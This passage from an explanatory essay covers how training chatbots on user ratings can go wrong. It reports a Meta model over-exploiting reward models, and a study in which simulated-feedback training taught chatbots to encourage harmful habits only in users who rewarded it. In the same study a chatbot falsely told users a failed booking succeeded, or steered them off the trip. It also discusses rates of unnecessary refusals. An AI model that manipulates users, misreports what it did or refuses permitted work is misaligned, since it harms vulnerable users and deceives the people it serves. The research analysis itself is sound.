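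Even with trained raters, Meta optimized one version of its model too heavily for reward model scores. Before each release, the team measured how often its reward models scored the new version's replies above the old version's. For version 12, the reward model trained on user traffic did so 71 percent of the time, but the one trained on internal chats did so only 44 percent of the time. Engagement among active users fell by 2.9 percent, and the replies were full of emojis. The team then set a limit of 65 percent because it believed a higher rate means the model is exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The next three versions stayed below the limit, and engagement recovered.

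This is encouraging, but the team changed its annotation guidelines and training data at the same time, so the limit may not explain all of the result. The limit also protects engagement. If users like a chatbot because it flatters them, both reward models could give flattery high scores, with no sign of a problem.

### Manipulating only the users who reward it

A chatbot can also learn to treat people differently depending on what they will approve of. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained small open models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users with problems such as drug addiction asked for support. Some gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged the habit, and the rest preferred honest advice.

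Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their habits, it learned to identify those users from the information it had about them. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers often described these users in ways that hinted they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify, but the result held without such hints.

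Training leads there because a chatbot gets the most approval by treating users differently. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users will approve only if the chatbot encourages them, and the other 980 only if it doesn't. Encouraging everyone gets 20 thumbs-up and encouraging nobody gets 980, but a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can get all 1,000 by encouraging only the 20.

Limiting the number of ratings per person would not prevent this, though it helps when a few enthusiasts dominate the data. Each of the 1,000 users in the example has only one vote, and the targeted chatbot still wins because it gives each group what that group rewards.

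In another setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing standard safety examples into the training data, had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the models' scores on public safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was solved.

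They then had a second language model read the conversations and discard any in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. In one version, this model used a set of written principles, similar to the "constitutions" that some companies use. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket. The chatbot instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York, which was harder to recognise as manipulation than an obvious lie.

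Collecting ratings later might not solve this either. The researchers tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but the process was too unstable to make the models much more harmful. They expect better methods for training on long conversations to make manipulation more effective. A chatbot rewarded over several weeks has more time to influence the person who rates it.

No real users took part in these experiments, and the simulated ratings were deliberately easy to exploit. Commercial developers also combine user ratings with other rewards, as OpenAI and Meta did. The experiments therefore can't show how often this happens in real products. They do show that it can happen without anyone intending it, and that averaging over all users can hide it. Developers who train on feedback would do well to check separately how their chatbot treats people who seem isolated or dependent on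 it.

### Has demand for sexual or violent content made chatbots worse?

The evidence that users sometimes prefer replies that could harm them is fairly good, though it comes from voluntary ratings. The evidence that training for approval can make a chatbot worse is stronger. Meta's live test isolated the effect of rewarding hearts, and GPT-4o is a plausible case of the same problem on a much larger scale.

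It is a much bigger step to say that requests for sex, violence or abuse have made the chatbots people use today worse. The argument is that people who want such content reward a chatbot for providing it and punish it for refusing, so the next model refuses less, even when it should refuse. Each part of this is plausible, and some of Meta's findings fit:

- Han and colleagues, whose reward model for hearts penalised some justified refusals, generally found that a higher reward for hearts went with a lower one for safety.
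- Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where one would expect much of the romantic and sexual demand.
- When Nie and colleagues chose training prompts by looking for low reward scores, they got four times too many role-play and romantic ones, because long conversations tend to score lower.

But none of these findings is enough to establish the argument. The paper on hearts doesn't report what the refused requests were about, so they could have been for erotica, medical advice or weapons. The most visible change in those models was a more cheerful tone. The excess of romantic prompts came from a flaw in how the team measured difficulty, which it fixed by choosing prompts where the quality of the replies varied most. The team also capped each character at 3 percent of the conversations, however popular. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o doesn't mention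 sexual or violent requests at all.

Fewer refusals can also be an improvement. In Meta's character models, unnecessary refusals fell from over 20 percent to under 5 percent of replies on a sample of user traffic. Some of the people who benefited were presumably writing harmless love stories. Counting such a drop as damage would require evidence that the model had also become more willing to help with requests it should refuse, such as the one from the man whose former partner had asked for space.
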